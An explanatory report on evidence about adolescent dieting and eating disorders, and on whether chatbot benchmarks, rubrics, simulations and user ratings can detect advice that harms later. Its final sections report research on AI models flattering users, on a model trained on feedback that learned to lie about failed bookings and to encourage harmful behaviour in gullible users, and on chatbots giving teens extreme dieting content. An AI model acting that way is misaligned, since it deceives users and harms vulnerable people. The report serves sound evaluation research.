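### Supervised treatment of young people

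Most of the evidence on adolescents comes from obesity treatment programmes, which usually combine changes in diet with exercise and professional support. *Intersection between Eating Disorders and Obesity in Youth* (Button, Persaud and colleagues, 2025) summarises the reviews, including a 2019 meta-analysis by Jebeile and colleagues of 30 studies in children and adolescents. The table shows the changes in symptoms found by the meta-analysis, measured in standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary between people). Negative numbers mean symptoms fell.

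| Symptom | Change by end of treatment | Change by later follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Overall eating disorder risk | −0.10 (not significant) | −0.31 |
| Bulimic symptoms | −0.33 | −0.25 (not significant) |
| Binge eating | −0.59 | No pooled figure |
| Emotional eating | −0.15 | −0.26 |
| Concern about eating | −0.19 (not significant) | −0.50 |
| Drive for thinness | −0.17 | −0.38 |

A fall of 0.59 is substantial. It would give the average participant a lower score than about 72% of participants had at the start. Follow-up ranged from six months to six years, and none of the averages got worse. But each figure is based on two to nine studies.

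The figures also compare the same participants before and after treatment, not treated participants with untreated ones. People often seek treatment when they are doing badly, and some would have improved without it. A 2024 review by Colombo and colleagues, which Button and colleagues also summarise, avoided this problem by using eight randomised trials. It found no difference between treatment and control groups for most eating behaviours. Dietary restraint rose more in the treated groups, by 0.42 standard deviations, but the difference had disappeared by follow-up. The controlled evidence is stronger for the claim that supervised treatment does no harm on average than for the claim that it reduces symptoms.

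If restraint caused binge eating, the adolescents whose restraint rose most should binge more. *Dietary restraint, binge eating and adherence* tested this in a trial with 141 adolescents with obesity. Changes in restraint did not correlate with changes in binge eating after 4 or 16 weeks. By week 52, only 92 participants had data to analyse.

There is more evidence for adults, and it points the same way. *Eating disorder risk during behavioral weight management in adults* (2023) covered 49 trials with 6,337 participants. *A systematic mapping review of individual participant factors* (Melville, Jebeile and colleagues, 2026) draws on this and other reviews. It concludes that eating disorder risk falls or stays the same for most adolescents and adults in weight management programmes, but that a small subset may do badly.

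An average can easily hide such a subset. If 95 of 100 participants improved by 0.4 standard deviations and the other five got worse by a full standard deviation, the average change would be −0.33, the same as for bulimic symptoms in the table. Button and colleagues estimate that 5–10% of participants may need extra support for disordered eating. They caution that this estimate comes from a few trials and that nobody has shown that the treatment is the cause.

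Melville and colleagues belong to the EDIT Collaboration, an international group formed in 2021 to find out who gets worse. The group collects each participant's data from the original trials, because published averages can't show whether, say, teenagers with a history of dieting respond differently. It identified 106 eligible trials and obtained data from 42. It has not yet published the pooled results on individual risk, and its papers so far describe what the trials recorded and what the programmes contained. In *Unpacking weight management interventions measuring eating disorder risk in adults*, published in June, Lister, Khalid and colleagues (2026) still left it to future research to establish which features of a programme raise or lower the risk.

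Even the pooled data may not be enough to answer the question that matters most for a teenage dieter, because only 6 of the 20 adolescent datasets recorded any history of dieting, 5 recorded a history of eating disorders, and none recorded past trauma.

### Twins and genes

A co-twin study can reduce confounding without assigning anyone to a diet, because it compares twins who differ in an exposure such as dieting. Identical twins share almost all their genes and usually their home, so if the twin who dieted gains more weight than the one who didn't, genes and family background are unlikely to be the reason. An illness, a coach or a circle of friends that affected only one twin could still explain the difference. The design also doesn't rule out reverse causation, since one twin may have dieted because she was already gaining weight.

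Mendelian randomisation relies on people inheriting their genetic variants more or less at random from their parents. Some variants raise BMI slightly. If people who carry more of them also have more eating disorders, higher BMI is probably a cause, because a later illness can't change the genes someone was born with. This inference fails if the variants affect eating disorders through something other than BMI, such as appetite. That is a serious problem here because appetite is what Stice suspects.

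These designs support only limited conclusions about dieting. A twin study of body dissatisfaction tests how teenagers feel about their bodies, whether or not they diet. Mendelian randomisation on BMI tests the effect of weight. Either could strengthen the case for a common cause of dieting and illness, but neither can show that dieting is harmless. Twin comparisons of dieters and non-dieters do test the effect of dieting, but those that measure only weight gain don't test whether dieting leads to eating disorders.

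### Which group does a chatbot user resemble?

The trial participants differ in nearly every way that might matter from a teenager who asks a chatbot for a diet plan. Researchers on CALERIE 2 excluded anyone with an eating disorder, significant symptoms of one, or a marked disturbance of body image. Obesity trials also regularly screen out people with eating disorders. A chatbot may ask a few questions, but it can't examine the user, who can give whatever answers get her the plan.

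The programmes also involve a lot of contact with other people. Lister, Khalid and colleagues (2025), in *Components of Adolescent Behavioural Interventions With Eating Disorder Outcomes*, catalogued 54 versions of treatment from 23 trials in adolescents. The median length was 26 weeks, and 70% involved a support person. Most had weekly visits, or frequent visits that became rarer over time. Someone was therefore likely to notice if a participant started to do badly. All these participants were overweight or had obesity, whereas a girl who asks a chatbot for a plan may have no medical reason to lose weight.

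Stewart and colleagues defend dieting but accept that their evidence comes from supervised programmes. They warn that unsupervised dieting by adolescents, fad diets and diets promoted on social media may do harm, and they call for studies with less supervision.

Dieting on one's own isn't always dangerous either. Button and colleagues report that, of 412 adolescents with obesity who had tried to lose weight by themselves, 69% had made healthier changes, such as eating more fruit and vegetables, while 31% reported disordered eating or unhealthy weight-control practices. They also describe a model by Haynos and colleagues that classifies dieting by how extreme the behaviour is and by the attitude behind it. The model ranges from moderate changes made flexibly and for health to extreme changes made rigidly.

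A chatbot user falls between the trial participants and the teenagers in the cohort studies. Like a trial participant, she may get a structured, moderate plan, and the chatbot can keep reminding her to eat regular meals. But no one has screened her, and no one may notice if she eats less than the plan says. Screening and supervision are the main reasons to trust the trial results, and in both she is closer to the teenagers.

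### From the effect of dieting to the effect of advice

A developer needs to know what difference a chatbot's answer makes, and the effect of dieting is only part of that. Many teenagers who ask for a diet plan would diet whatever the chatbot wrote, so the plan changes only what kind of diet they follow.

Suppose 1,000 teenagers ask a chatbot for a diet plan, and 700 of them would diet even without its help. Suppose also that dieting causes illness in 1% of those who do it. If the chatbot refuses, there will be seven cases. If its plan persuades 100 more to diet and changes nothing else, there will be eight. If the plan is also milder than what they would have tried, and only 0.8% of the 800 dieters fall ill, there will be 6.4 cases on average, fewer than if the chatbot had refused. If the plan is stricter and the figure is 1.5%, there will be 12.

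Proof that dieting is harmful would not show that the advice was harmful. Even if moderate dieting is safe, a chatbot could have done harm by encouraging it in someone who was already falling ill. The Project EAT study of magazine articles is confounded, like the studies of dieting, because the girls chose what to read.

Even if Stice is right, the cohort results are useful to a developer, because a factor that only marks a risk can still identify who needs care. If teenagers who diet severely are often in the early stages of an eating disorder, a request for a drastic plan is a good reason to ask how the user is doing and suggest that she see a doctor, whether or not the diet itself would cause the harm. For moderate requests, the evidence gives no firm estimate of harm or benefit.

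## Can tests of a chatbot's answers catch advice that harms later?

Tests of a chatbot's answers can catch advice that experts already believe is dangerous, even if the damage would take years to appear. But they can't reveal a late harm nobody has thought of, because the score doesn't depend on what later happens to any user.

### What chatbots tell teenagers who ask about weight loss

In *Artificial intelligence diet plans underestimate nutrient intake compared to dietitians in adolescents*, Bilen, Kalkan and Yılmaz Önal (2026) asked five chatbots, ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.1, Bing Chat and Perplexity, for three-day weight-loss plans. The plans were for four fictional 15-year-olds, a boy and a girl who were overweight and a boy and a girl with obesity. The researchers wrote the requests in simple Turkish, as a teenager might, and gave age, sex, height and weight.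 The chatbots produced 60 daily menus. A dietitian who specialises in adolescents wrote one reference menu for each teenager.

The chatbots' menus averaged about 700 kcal a day less than the dietitian's. For 95% of menus, the difference should range from a slight excess to a shortfall of about 1,400 kcal a day. The menus were also unusually low in carbohydrate, which the researchers think may reflect the popularity of low-carbohydrate diets online.

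Part of the gap comes from the comparison itself. The requests were for weight loss, but the dietitian followed guidelines under which the two overweight teenagers should only hold their weight steady or gain more slowly, so their menus did not restrict energy. The two with obesity got a moderate reduction. If the dietitian had applied the same reduction to all four, the average gap would have been about a third smaller, but still large. The chatbots wrote a plan for every weight-loss request, whereas the dietitian in effect turned down half of them.

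Bilen and colleagues also treated the 60 menus as independent in their main test, although the three days of a plan answer the same request, so their margin of error is probably too narrow. Another dietitian might have written different reference menus, and nobody ate the meals the chatbots planned. A real teenager might leave out her weight, or reply to the plan and ask for changes. None of the invented teenagers was of normal weight, so the results don't show what the chatbots would write for a girl with no medical reason to diet. The models have also changed since the study, and OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT a month before the paper came out.

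The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested more alarming requests in *Fake Friend* (2025), an audit of ChatGPT covering eating disorders, self-harm and drugs. According to Altiorem's summary, also titled *Fake friend*, researchers registered as 13-year-olds and received harmful content within minutes, including on extreme dieting. ChatGPT did not require proof of age or parental permission. Such an audit proves that a failure can happen, but doesn't measure how often it happens to ordinary users.

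### Advice that is wrong only for some people

A diet plan can follow official guidelines and still be dangerous for the person who asked for it. For *From Symptoms to Systems*, Winecoff and Klyman (2025) interviewed 15 clinicians, researchers and advocates who specialise in eating disorders, and sorted the risks the interviewees described into seven categories.

| Risk | Example |
|---|---|
| General diet and health advice | A "healthy" diet plan for a user the chatbot knows nothing about |
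| Encouraging disordered behaviours | Practical help with a clearly harmful way of losing weight |
| Helping to conceal symptoms | Advice on keeping an illness from parents |
| "Thinspiration" | Pictures or text that present extreme thinness as an ideal |
| Reinforcing negative beliefs about oneself | Agreeing with a user that she is worse than her friends |
| Excessive focus on the body | Workouts aimed at one part of the body |
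| Narrow views of eating disorders | Implying that only thin, white, young women have them |

General advice is the hardest of these to test for. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, one of the psychologists interviewed, said that such advice "might not be wrong for a general population" but would be wrong for people vulnerable to an eating disorder. Another, Brittany Matheson, pointed out that a doughnut is a poor breakfast for someone with diabetes but could be the healthiest choice for someone with anorexia. Clinicians use tone, history and body language to work out why a person is asking, but a grader who reads a single request has almost none of this information.

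The experts also disagreed about whether weight-loss advice is ever more helpful than harmful. A test has to score some answers above others, so whoever writes it must decide which experts are right. The interviews can't settle the question, because they record professional judgement, not what happened to people who used chatbots. Winecoff and Klyman also began recruiting in their own networks, and some of the experts knew little about AI.

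Existing tests have often left out general advice. The first safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, had a category for eating disorders but explicitly excluded dieting advice and negative body image. A chatbot could have earned a perfect score in that category while writing diet plans for any 15-year-old who asked.

### Which words make a chatbot comply

In *Food Noise & False Safety*, Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026) tested how the wording of a prompt changes a chatbot's answer. Each prompt combined a context (what the user reveals about herself) with a request (what she wants), and each part was either neutral or risky. A risky context mentions the user's or a friend's eating disorder, or makes a misleading claim such as having a specialist's approval. A risky request asks for something like a severely restrictive meal plan. The researchers gave 11,712 prompts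 to three small models from 2024 that anyone can download. The table shows how often each model refused completely.

| Context | Request | Qwen 2.5 | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Neutral | Risky | 0% | 2% | 16% |
| Risky | Neutral | 46% | 94% | 46% |
| Risky | Risky | 70% | 83% | 97% |

The models' answers depended much more on the context than on the request. The models usually gave a severely restrictive plan to users who asked for one and mentioned no illness. A clinician reviewed a sample of these answers and judged 15 of the 21 from each model unsafe. The 15-year-old who asks for a weight-loss plan is in the same position as these users, because she has no diagnosis to mention.

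When the user falsely claimed professional authority, Qwen complied much more often, while Gemma still mostly refused. Safeguards were weaker when requests used less familiar names for eating disorders. When requests mentioned calories, the answers tended to include more numbers and more discussion of restriction.

The clinician, a co-author and the only rater, judged only 45% of the 268 sampled answers safe. Three quarters of the prompts contained a deliberate risk, so this figure does not estimate how often answers are safe in ordinary use. No prompt gave the user's age, and larger commercial models may behave differently. Every complete refusal in the sample counted as safe, but the clinicians Pucci and colleagues consulted warned that refusing is not enough and that a good answer also needs empathy.

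### Tessa, a chatbot that changed after its experts had approved it

A test also applies only to the version that the testers saw. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, shut down Tessa, its chatbot for people with eating disorders, after it began giving weight-loss advice. Winecoff and Klyman recount that Tessa had been in use for more than a year and had at first received good feedback. NEDA said that Tessa was designed to give only prewritten answers, and that the technology provider had switched to generative AI without telling the charity. The switch replaced answers that specialists had vetted with answers that nobody had vetted. Users noticed the change because weight-loss advice was plainly wrong for an eating-disorder service, though it would have looked ordinary coming from a general-purpose chatbot.

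### How a rubric test works

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging an answer. Rubric tests make it possible to apply expert opinion to thousands of answers without an expert reading each one. They usually work like this:

1. Experts write criteria for a request and give each a number of points, with negative points for dangerous content.
2. The chatbot answers the request.
3. A second language model, the grader, decides which criteria the answer meets.
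4. A program adds up the points and divides them by the highest possible total.
5. The program averages the scores over all the requests in the test.

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, is a well-known test of this type and uses criteria written by physicians. Anthropic reports its models' results on HealthBench and HealthBench Professional, but lists them under capabilities, separately from its safety tests.

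The invented rubric below compares three possible answers to the 15-year-old who gives her age and asks for a weight-loss plan: a strict plan, a moderate plan, and a reply that asks questions before offering any plan.

| Criterion | Points | Strict plan | Moderate plan | Questions first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes her age into account | +4 | – | +4 | +4 |
| Asks why she wants to lose weight | +5 | – | – | +5 |
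| Suggests seeing a doctor or dietitian | +5 | – | +5 | +5 |
| Gives practical help with meals | +3 | +3 | +3 | – |
| Is clear and friendly | +3 | +3 | +3 | – |
| Provides far less food than a 15-year-old needs | −10 | −10 | – | – |
| **Total out of 20** | | **−4** | **15** | **14** |

The grader can fail the strict plan within seconds, even though any eating disorder might take years to appear. This is possible because the Victorian cohort study has already linked severe dieting to a much higher risk of illness, and the experts have turned that finding into a ten-point penalty. A rubric can catch a late harm whenever someone already suspects it and can describe what it looks like in the text.

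The moderate plan scores one point more than asking questions first, and whether it should depends on whether dieting causes illness. An expert who thinks moderate dieting makes some girls ill might deduct four points for any diet plan that comes before questions about the girl's health. The moderate plan would then score 11 and lose. An expert who accepts Stice's argument that dieting is mostly a sign of risk, not a cause, would leave the rubric as it is. A more accurate grader would not help, because the experts disagree about the effects of dieting, not about what the answer contains.

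Now suppose the moderate plan comes in two versions, one of which adds a cheerful weekly message comparing the girl's progress with the week before, and that ten years from now researchers find such messages made some teenagers ill. Both versions score 15 today because no criterion covers weekly messages, and testing more answers would not change that. An expert can add the criterion only after someone learns of the harm from what happened to people.

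The experts could try to cover the gap with a broad criterion, such as "contains nothing likely to harm her in later years". A capable grader might then object to the weekly messages based on research on similar habits. This could catch harms that nobody had listed but that could be predicted from existing knowledge. However, the grader would have to predict later harm, and the score alone wouldn't show whether its predictions were accurate.

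An average score can also hide a few dangerous answers, so for a harm that affects few users, the number of serious failures is more informative. Graders also make mistakes. Winecoff and Klyman cite research in which automated tools for detecting thinspiration often misread its tone compared with experts.

### What developers now test

Anthropic publishes separate results for disordered eating. The table shows how often its model Claude Fable 5.1 behaved acceptably in September 2026, with results for suicide and self-harm for comparison. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model receives before the conversation starts. Anthropic's consumer service has one, but a company that builds a product on the model has to write its own.

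| Test | No system prompt | Consumer service |
|---|---|---|
| Disordered eating, single request | 95.7% | 99.4% |
| Suicide and self-harm, single request | 99.3% | 100% |
| Suicide and self-harm, whole conversation | 60% | 94% |
| Disordered eating, whole conversation | No score | No score |

For disordered eating, the model failed on about one risky request in 23 without the system prompt and one in 175 with it. The system prompt includes an instruction to avoid precise diet figures when a conversation shows signs of disordered eating, which helps only if there are signs. The model refused none of the harmless requests in this test, which included questions about nutrition, recovery and body image. Anthropic's examples of risky requests are obviously dangerous. Neither the risky nor the harmless examples include an ordinary request for a weight-loss plan, which is the hardest kind to classify.

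The results for suicide and self-harm suggest that testing single requests can make a model look safer than it is. Without a system prompt, the model handled 99.3% of single requests acceptably but only 60% of whole conversations, with a margin of error of 14 points. The conversation test is harder, because a simulated user may try to steer the model off course and a single lapse can fail the whole conversation. But conversations matter for disordered eating too, since a teenager may keep coming back for variations on a plan, and Anthropic has no score for such conversations.

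Its policy experts read such conversations instead. They found that the new model was less likely than its predecessor to volunteer personal figures to users who described binge eating. It still tended to calculate numbers for users who described restricting their food, mostly to persuade them to eat more. It was also more willing than its predecessor to comment on a user's health from a photograph of her body, though the system prompt reduced this problem.

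Anthropic's consumer service has a minimum age of 18, so a 15-year-old is not supposed to use it. Companies that serve minors through Anthropic's models must add their own safeguards, and the published figures don't cover those products. The figures also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version ten weeks after the tests of Fable 5.1 came out.

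OpenAI allows teenagers to use ChatGPT. Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI boosts mental health safeguards for teens* reports that the company introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August, with protections that cover eating disorders and alerts to parents in some high-risk situations. Having these safeguards does not show how well they work. OpenAI also says that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than its predecessor in serious cases where the danger comes from the context rather than an explicit request. That skill is relevant to diet plans, although the claim covers many kinds of danger. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that a lack of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings, and the same caution applies to tests of health advice.

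OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* also introduced a set of requests that tests whether ChatGPT's answers encourage unhealthy emotional dependence on it. Dependence may take months to develop, but a grader can look for the sort of answer that OpenAI has decided in advance would encourage it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* reports that an updated GPT-5 complied with the company's guidelines in 92% of more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations. Consistent with the automated scores, outside experts found 39% fewer undesirable answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o.

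These results show that the answers came closer to what OpenAI and its experts wanted, but not that users were better off. In *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, Common Sense Media judged the major chatbots unsuitable for supporting teenagers' mental health, including with eating disorders. One of its reasons was that teenagers and parents see a chatbot do well on homework and assume it is just as reliable about health.

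### Asking people to predict the long-term effect

A test can go beyond a fixed list of criteria by asking raters which advice will do the most good in the long run. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Gives Advice*, took 50 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. For each post, they collected two popular human replies and generated two more with GPT-4o and GPT-5. Then 161 raters, who didn't know the sources, ranked the replies by overall effectiveness. The raters then ranked them again, this time imagining that the person followed the advice consistently for the next few months and considering motivation and lasting benefit.

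Raters ranked the AI replies above the human ones for both overall effectiveness and long-term benefit, and the gap was larger for long-term benefit. GPT-4o and GPT-5 were about equal for overall effectiveness. GPT-4o ranked higher for long-term benefit, but the difference was not statistically significant.

In a second study, 49 raters compared replies to 25 of the posts, all edited by an AI model. They preferred human replies that the model had improved on its own for overall effectiveness, but GPT-4o replies that it had improved for long-term benefit. A developer who asks only which reply is better may therefore be training towards something other than what raters expect to help in the long term, and adding a question about long-term benefit takes little effort.

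Kumar and colleagues did not follow anyone who took the advice, so we can't tell from their study whether the raters' expectations were right. They note that their long-term question does not replace a safety evaluation. The raters were online workers with jobs such as teaching, human resources, counselling or fitness training. The researchers call them experts but concede that they may not technically be. The raters also found GPT-4o slightly more inclined than GPT-5 to please the reader, yet tended to rank it higher for the long term. Its advice may have been better, but the warmth that wins immediate approval could also have influenced their long-term rankings.

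Real specialists would know more about diet plans, but they might disagree. Patton and Stice interpreted the evidence on dieting differently, and so did the experts whom Winecoff and Klyman interviewed. A panel's average forecast would therefore partly depend on who was on it. A forecast covering only a few months would also be too short for many of the outcomes in the cohort studies. Ranking by expected benefit can hide a rare harm, because expected benefit is an average.

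Researchers could test the forecasts by collecting them before a trial and comparing them with the results. Raters would read the advice for each group and predict which group would do better, and by how much. If they were right across many trials, developers would have reason to trust their forecasts about untried advice. We can't assume they would be right, because in a UK trial, chatbot advice that had scored well for safety brought users no lasting benefit.

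### Simulating a user for months

Another way is to extend the tests with simulated users. In Anthropic's tests, each simulated user lasts for only one conversation. A longer simulation could bring the same invented 15-year-old back every week for a year. She would remember the plan, report how it was going and ask for changes, while a program tracked her mood, her eating and how much she thought about her weight.

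Such a simulation can reveal how the chatbot behaves over time. It might give a careful answer in week one but, by week nine, stop taking into account that the user is 15. It might also agree to a slightly stricter plan each time until it accepts one it would have refused at the start. Anthropic found a similar weakness even within single conversations, where the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. Kumar and colleagues also suggest that realistic simulations could expose failures before release. These failures are all in the chatbot's behavior, and a simulation can reveal them as long as the simulated user asks what a real one might ask.

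The programmers, however, have to decide how the girl responds. Suppose 1,000 simulated girls ask for a plan, and the chatbot persuades 100 who would not otherwise have dieted to diet moderately. If the programmers treat the Victorian figures as cause and effect, each of the 100 has a 1 in 40 chance of an eating disorder within a year instead of 1 in 500, and the simulation will produce 2.3 extra cases on average (100/40 − 100/500). If they follow Stice, it will produce none. The chatbot writes the same words in both versions, so the 2.3 extra cases come from the programmers' assumption.

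Using a language model to simulate the girl does not remove the assumption, because the model's predictions about what happens next are based on how people write about dieting. Those predictions may be good, but a developer can't check them by running the simulation again.

Anthropic tested whether a version of its model with fewer safeguards could run a campaign to manipulate people on social media. The scores fell in the range that Anthropic associates with a serious level of risk, but it called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people. Likewise, a year of good health in a simulated user doesn't prove that a diet plan is safe for real ones. Developers who use simulated consequences in training face the same problem.

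A simulation would be somewhat more trustworthy if it predicted results that its makers had not used to build it. The trial of 123 women on different diets would be a demanding test, because binge eating rose only temporarily in the group on the stricter diet. A simulation that reproduced this rise and fall would have captured something about how dieting affects people over time. But the women in the trial were supervised adults, so its predictions might not hold for a 15-year-old dieting on her own.

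## Can users' ratings reveal a harm that comes later?

Ratings can reveal a late harm only if many users suffer it, recognise it, blame the chatbot and come back to say so. A rating given on the day records how the user feels about the answer and what she expects from it. The rating is useful when she can check the answer herself, for example by running code the chatbot wrote. A 15-year-old who asks for a diet plan can check that it is clear, friendly and what she asked for, but she can only guess how it will affect her over the next three years.

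Her later ratings may be even more misleading than her first. If she loses some weight in the first weeks, she may take this as proof that the plan works and rate the next answer higher. If she then becomes ill, she may stop using the chatbot, or keep using it without rating its answers. The developer would then have her favorable early ratings but none from after she became ill.

Users who leave politely are also easy to misread. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a small language model ran errands such as shopping for simulated users and learned from the attempts that seemed to please them. Some users who got nothing thanked the model warmly for its effort and left. In three of five runs, the software that interpreted users' reactions counted one to three of these exits as successes on the first night. The model learned from them, its test scores fell to between 0 and 3, and it never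 recovered. In the other two runs, it reached 55 and 57.

### How far 25 illnesses can move an average

Suppose 1,000 girls follow a chatbot's moderate diet plan and 80% of them give it a thumbs-up. In the Victorian cohort, Patton and colleagues found that about 1 in 40 girls who dieted moderately developed an eating disorder within 12 months. At that rate, 25 of the 1,000 would develop one. If each of the 25 learned of her illness immediately and could change her rating, approval would fall by at most 2.5 percentage points, from 80% to 77.5%, and only if all 25 had first approved of the plan and then switched to a thumbs-down.

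This calculation overstates the effect of the advice because it assumes that the whole association between dieting and illness is causal. Fewer than 1 in 500 non-dieters fell ill, so up to two of the 25 girls might have fallen ill without dieting, and confounding could account for many more. Many of the girls would also have dieted without the chatbot. If the plan persuaded only 100 of the 1,000 to diet, it would add 2.3 cases, even if dieting caused the entire difference in risk. Those cases could lower approval by about a quarter of a point.

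A large developer could detect a fall of 2.5 points with about 4,200 ratings for each of two versions, by the usual statistical standards (an 80% chance of finding a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm). But if only one in five of the ill girls changed her rating, the fall would be half a point, and the developer would need about 100,000 ratings per version, all from girls who had asked for diet plans. A company with a billion users might have that many, but it still wouldn't know what caused the fall, since a slightly blunter tone could also lower ratings by half a point.

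If early weight loss led 50 girls who had been lukewarm about the plan to approve of it, approval would rise by five points, twice the largest fall the illnesses could cause. A plan that made 25 girls ill would then have a higher approval rating than one that had no effect on anyone.

Averaging approval is part of the problem. A developer that counted illnesses would find 25 among the dieters and at most two among 1,000 similar girls who did not diet, a difference that is hard to miss. But a developer that sees only ratings can't make this count, because a thumbs-down doesn't show whether the user became ill.

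### When people like the advice that misleads them

Ratings can also miss a common effect if people enjoy the advice that causes it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on advice about personal conflicts. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict taken from a Reddit forum, whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each participant then read an AI answer that either approved of the behaviour or criticised it. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified.

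The table shows how the answers of people who got the approving AI differed from those of people who got the critical one.

| What participants reported | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the AI's answers | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
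| Trust in the AI's morality | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |

A developer who collected only the last four measures would choose the approving version. The researchers found the other effects because they also asked about the conflict, and a thumbs-up button does not collect that information.

These figures come from the 2025 preprint. The study later appeared in *Science*, and Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) describes a similar pattern in that version, among more than 2,400 participants. Participants rated the approving and the critical AI as equally objective, so they apparently didn't notice the flattery. The university says one reason is that the models rarely told users outright that they were right and instead expressed approval in neutral, academic-sounding language.

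The experiments compare approval with disapproval, not with a balanced answer. Some of the gap in ratings may exist because people dislike a chatbot instructed to find them at fault, and some of the gap in willingness to apologise may exist because criticism made people more willing. It is also unclear how much harm the approving version did, since the real conflicts were deliberately ambiguous and some participants may have had no reason to apologise. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions straight after the conversation and did not check what people did later, although a later trial followed users of sycophantic chatbots for three weeks.

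The result is still relevant to the diet plan. A girl who asks for one has usually already decided that she should lose weight. A chatbot that agrees is likely to please her more than one that asks why, and her rating will reflect that whether or not she should lose weight.

### Students who didn't notice that they had learned less

People can also miss a loss that has already happened. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, the students practised, and then they sat an exam without any help. Some classes practised with only their textbook and notes. Others also had either a GPT-4 chatbot that worked much like ChatGPT or a tutor version that had the correct solutions and gave hints instead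 of answers.

The scores below are out of 100. For each of the two AI groups, the score is the textbook group's average plus the estimated effect of the AI.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Tutor version | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Students who used the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the textbook group in practice and 17% worse in the exam. Those who used the tutor version did far better than the textbook group in practice and about the same in the exam.

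The researchers also surveyed the students at the end of each session. Their working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that students who had used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had done worse or learned less. Students who had used the tutor version thought they had done significantly better in the exam, but they had not. Even high-achieving students were too optimistic, according to Knowledge at Wharton, which is published by the business school where some of the researchers work.

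The students had just sat the exam, so delay can't explain their mistake. To notice the loss, a student would have had to know how she would have scored after practising with a textbook. The average loss was 5.4 points, while scores in the textbook group had a standard deviation of almost 28, so a slightly worse result would not have seemed unusual. The students had also done well during practice. The message they sent the chatbot most often was "What is the answer?", and the researchers think that students used it as a crutch.

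Asking the same students again a year later would not have helped, because they would still have had nothing to compare their results with. The researchers found the loss because they had a comparison group and independent graders. The trial doesn't show that the loss lasted, and the survey asked about learning, not about whether students liked the chatbot. But a student who thinks she learned as much as usual has no reason to rate the chatbot lower for teaching her less.

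### Why OpenAI withdrew a model that users had liked

OpenAI launched a sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025 because its tests and users' reactions looked good, although some expert testers had doubts. Those testers were more worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI staff had been discussing that risk for some time, but none of the company's pre-launch tests measured it.

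The company later described the launch as "the wrong call". On the night of Sunday 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

OpenAI announced several changes in its two accounts of the episode:

- It would add tests for sycophancy to its checks before launch.
- Problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, could block a launch even when A/B tests looked good.
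- Expert testers' impressions would count for more, and some users could volunteer to try a model early.
- It would revise how it collects and uses feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", as it put it in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

Most of these changes address a fault that OpenAI has now identified and can therefore test for. The promise about long-term satisfaction comes closest to addressing late harm, but neither account specifies how long a period OpenAI meant or how it would measure satisfaction over that time. Satisfaction also isn't the same as well-being, since the 15-year-old might be satisfied with her plan for a year while she was falling ill.

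OpenAI also defends the thumbs-down, saying it usually means something went wrong. That is plausible, and it makes complaints worth reading. But something may still have gone wrong when users gave a thumbs-up or didn't vote.

Meta has been more cautious about training on users' reactions, though it had a different goal. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators' preferences, because data on users' reactions remained noisy even after heavy filtering. The team did select training examples using predictions of whether users would give a thumbs-up and whether they would continue the conversation within ten minutes.

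The team did all this to increase engagement, which it measured in seven-day tests. The most successful new version increased the depth of engagement by 19.4%. These tests can't detect harm that begins in the second week, and compulsive use raises the engagement score.

### Training can single out the users who are easiest to please

A misleading rating does more damage when a developer trains on it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains the mechanism mathematically. Training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are more common among the model's high-scoring answers than among its answers overall. Suppose 20% of a model's answers flatter the user, but 40% of its best-rated answers do. Training the model to answer more like its best-rated answers will push the share of flattery from 20% towards 40%, even if no rater wanted to be flattered.

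In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how far this can go. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta with safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its answers. They then trained the model to produce more answers like those that got a thumbs-up and fewer like those that got a thumbs-down, and repeated the process with the new model.

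In the first experiments, every simulated user was set up to reward bad behaviour, and the model learned to behave badly within a few rounds. It encouraged drug use and theft when users wanted to hear that these were fine, and it told users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. The users couldn't see the error message, so the model got better ratings for lying than for telling the truth.

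Most people wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging them to harm themselves, so the researchers then reduced the share of therapy-like conversations with users who would, in one case to 2%. The background information about each user hinted at whether they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and to give everyone else appropriate advice. The researchers report that it did so even when the background information didn't reveal that these users were gullible.

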